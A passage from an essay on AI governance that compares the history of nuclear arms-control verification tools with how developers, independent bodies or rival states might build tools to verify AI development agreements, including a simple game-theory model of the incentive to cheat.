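| Los Alamos instruments for nuclear plants | First funding, December 1966 | Routine use in a factory, 1971 | About 5 years |
| CORRTEX | Development began, 1975 | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | 13 years |
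| AVNG, the Russian plutonium checker | Trilateral Initiative began, 1996 | Demonstration, 2009 | 13 years |

Two of these projects took less than two years. The seismic project used instruments that scientists already had, and the INF Treaty needed only a rough neutron count. The slowest two either needed access to a rival's test site or had to hide secrets while still convincing outsiders. Much of that delay was political, since Los Alamos used CORRTEX on American tests long before the Soviets allowed it into Kazakhstan.

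If AI follows the same pattern, governments could have chip counts and power meters within a year or two, but a data centre that both sides trust would take much longer. AI might speed up the programming. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this overstates the gain in productivity. A suspicious rival would still have to examine the software, however quickly it was written.

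The nuclear instruments benefited from their critics' suspicion. In the Joint Verification Experiment, CORRTEX and seismology each had expert critics who badly wanted to find a fault. Most AI tools haven't yet been tested by a hostile government's engineers.

Rivalry may also have produced stricter treaties. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on how thoroughly they provided for verification, with a maximum of 100. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, compared with 19 for the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that danger alone doesn't explain the scores. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the incentive and the power to demand strong checks from the other.

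That explanation fits the top three but not the fourth, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which scored 49. Iran was much weaker than the countries it negotiated with, and it accepted inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Unequal parties can therefore agree to strict verification if they get enough in return. The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, so the exact order shouldn't count for much.

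### The conflict of interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere, but he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. He says that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because the government requires bank supervision and can impose large fines. He also expects poorly paid evaluators to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to watch. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

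The Associated Press reported similar doubts in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules shortly before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years. OpenAI said that safety starts with what companies do themselves, and that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei also wants governments to require other developers to accept embedded evaluators. This partly answers Karpf, who still objects that Anthropic favours rules it already follows.

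Karpf's criticism applies more to judgements than to instruments. An outsider can look for flaws in a published proof system like FlashProve without trusting the company that wrote it, but an evaluator's opinion depends heavily on who pays the evaluator and who can end the arrangement. Developers could still bias the work by choosing which tools to build. FlashProve can't detect secret training, just as CORRTEX couldn't detect a secret test. There is no sign that Anthropic chose FlashProve for that reason, and it may simply have chosen the easier problem. But developers should not decide alone which problem to work on first.

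### Is this a developer's job?

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its approach to AI safety divided the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks come from the way many people, companies or AI systems interact, so changing what any one of them does wouldn't prevent the harm. The paper set these risks aside because each may need its own solution, and many require new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily create.

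That is a sensible limit for a technical paper, but competition between developers is a structural risk, and ordinary engineering is part of the solution. In a simple example with invented scores, two developers each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and the other scores 4. Without verification, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1 instead of 3.

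Now suppose a verification tool has a probability d of catching a cheat early, so that the other developer starts racing again and both score 1. If one developer keeps its promise, the other's expected score from cheating is:

4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

The average score for cheating is below 3, the score for keeping the agreement, when d is greater than 1/3. A tool that misses more than half of all cheating could therefore be good enough. But if secretly taking the lead were worth 10 instead of 4, the tool would have to catch a cheat at least 78 percent of the time. Anthropic calls the incentive to cheat "enormous", so 10 is probably more realistic than 4. The example also leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

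A developer that wants to slow down but fears its competitors therefore has a direct interest in verification. Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Building verification tools is a reasonable part of Anthropic's safety work, even if no developer can create the agreement.

An AI developer that builds verification tools shouldn't also decide what counts as a violation. Los Alamos built the neutron counters, but the IAEA decided how much missing plutonium was significant. If a developer built a power meter and also decided how much unexplained electricity use was acceptable, its competitors would have good reason to object.

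### Three ways to divide the work

The nuclear cases suggest different strengths and weaknesses for three possible arrangements. None is an exact match.

| Arrangement | Nearest nuclear case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build and outsiders test | AVNG, which a Russian weapons laboratory designed to check Russian plutonium | Worked in a demonstration, but too late for the initiative it was built for |
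| An independent body builds, with access to developers | The NRDC's seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Running within months, but the Soviet military wouldn't let them record weapons tests |
| Rivals build jointly | The Joint Verification Experiment | Both sides measured both explosions, and the 1990 protocol allowed both methods |

**Developers build and outsiders test.** This is the quickest way to use what developers know, and it suits software better than hardware because anyone can examine published code. Like AVNG, a meter inside Anthropic's data centre would be harder to trust, because an outsider would have to confirm that the company hadn't altered it or connected some chips through a cable it didn't measure.

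The testers also have to be free to publish the failures they find, as the team attacking the tools at Lucid Computing is. A developer that could redact the results of a failed test would lose much of the benefit of inviting outsiders.

**An independent body builds the tools.** Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international organisation for any AI treaty with many members. In their data on 33 arms control treaties, 95 percent of the arrangements in two-country treaties had the countries inspect each other, while about 47 percent of those in larger treaties used inspectors from an institution. They suggest continuously monitoring indicators such as electricity use and chip exports, with inspections when something looks wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because governments may be reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

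Staffing such a body would be difficult. The researchers estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. A large government could easily afford this, but a small research group couldn't for long. Better pay would also reduce the temptation that worries Karpf.

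Funding an independent AI laboratory wouldn't give it access to developers' equipment. The NRDC's scientists depended on the Soviet military's permission, and Princeton's physicists tested their method without real warheads. An independent AI laboratory would need a legal right to run experiments in a developer's data centres, including on the equipment the developer uses for its latest models.

**Rivals build jointly.** In 1988 the Americans and Soviets each brought their own instruments, so the Joint Verification Experiment was more a joint test than a joint design. It is still the most encouraging of the three cases. The experiment took place just over two years after the first technical talks in Geneva, and the treaty it was meant to help entered into force two years later. But the American and Soviet leaders both wanted progress by then, and neither the White House nor Beijing has shown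 a similar commitment to slowing AI.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verification may be one of the better subjects for rivals to work on together. The paper examines whether cooperation in each area of AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in something they build together. It finds these risks relatively low for verification methods and shared protocols. Some risk remains, though, as the American exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists showed.

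American and Chinese scientists already have contacts to build on. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers. The governments have done less together. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations article expresses doubt that China would join a pause, and notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's June essay.

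American companies could start by testing one another's verification tools, much as Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's work on warheads. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably enjoy finding flaws in each other's tools. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Testing each other's tools should be easier to justify than agreeing with competitors on how fast to develop AI, though the companies would still need legal advice.

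The best division of labour probably combines parts of all three. Developers and chip companies would contribute knowledge, software and access. A government-funded body would set the requirements, pay for the tests and publish the failures, much as ARPA directed Project Vela without building everything itself. If the tools are meant for an agreement with China, Chinese engineers should get a chance to break them early, because the warhead researchers found it hard to persuade the other side to accept a machine that was already finished.
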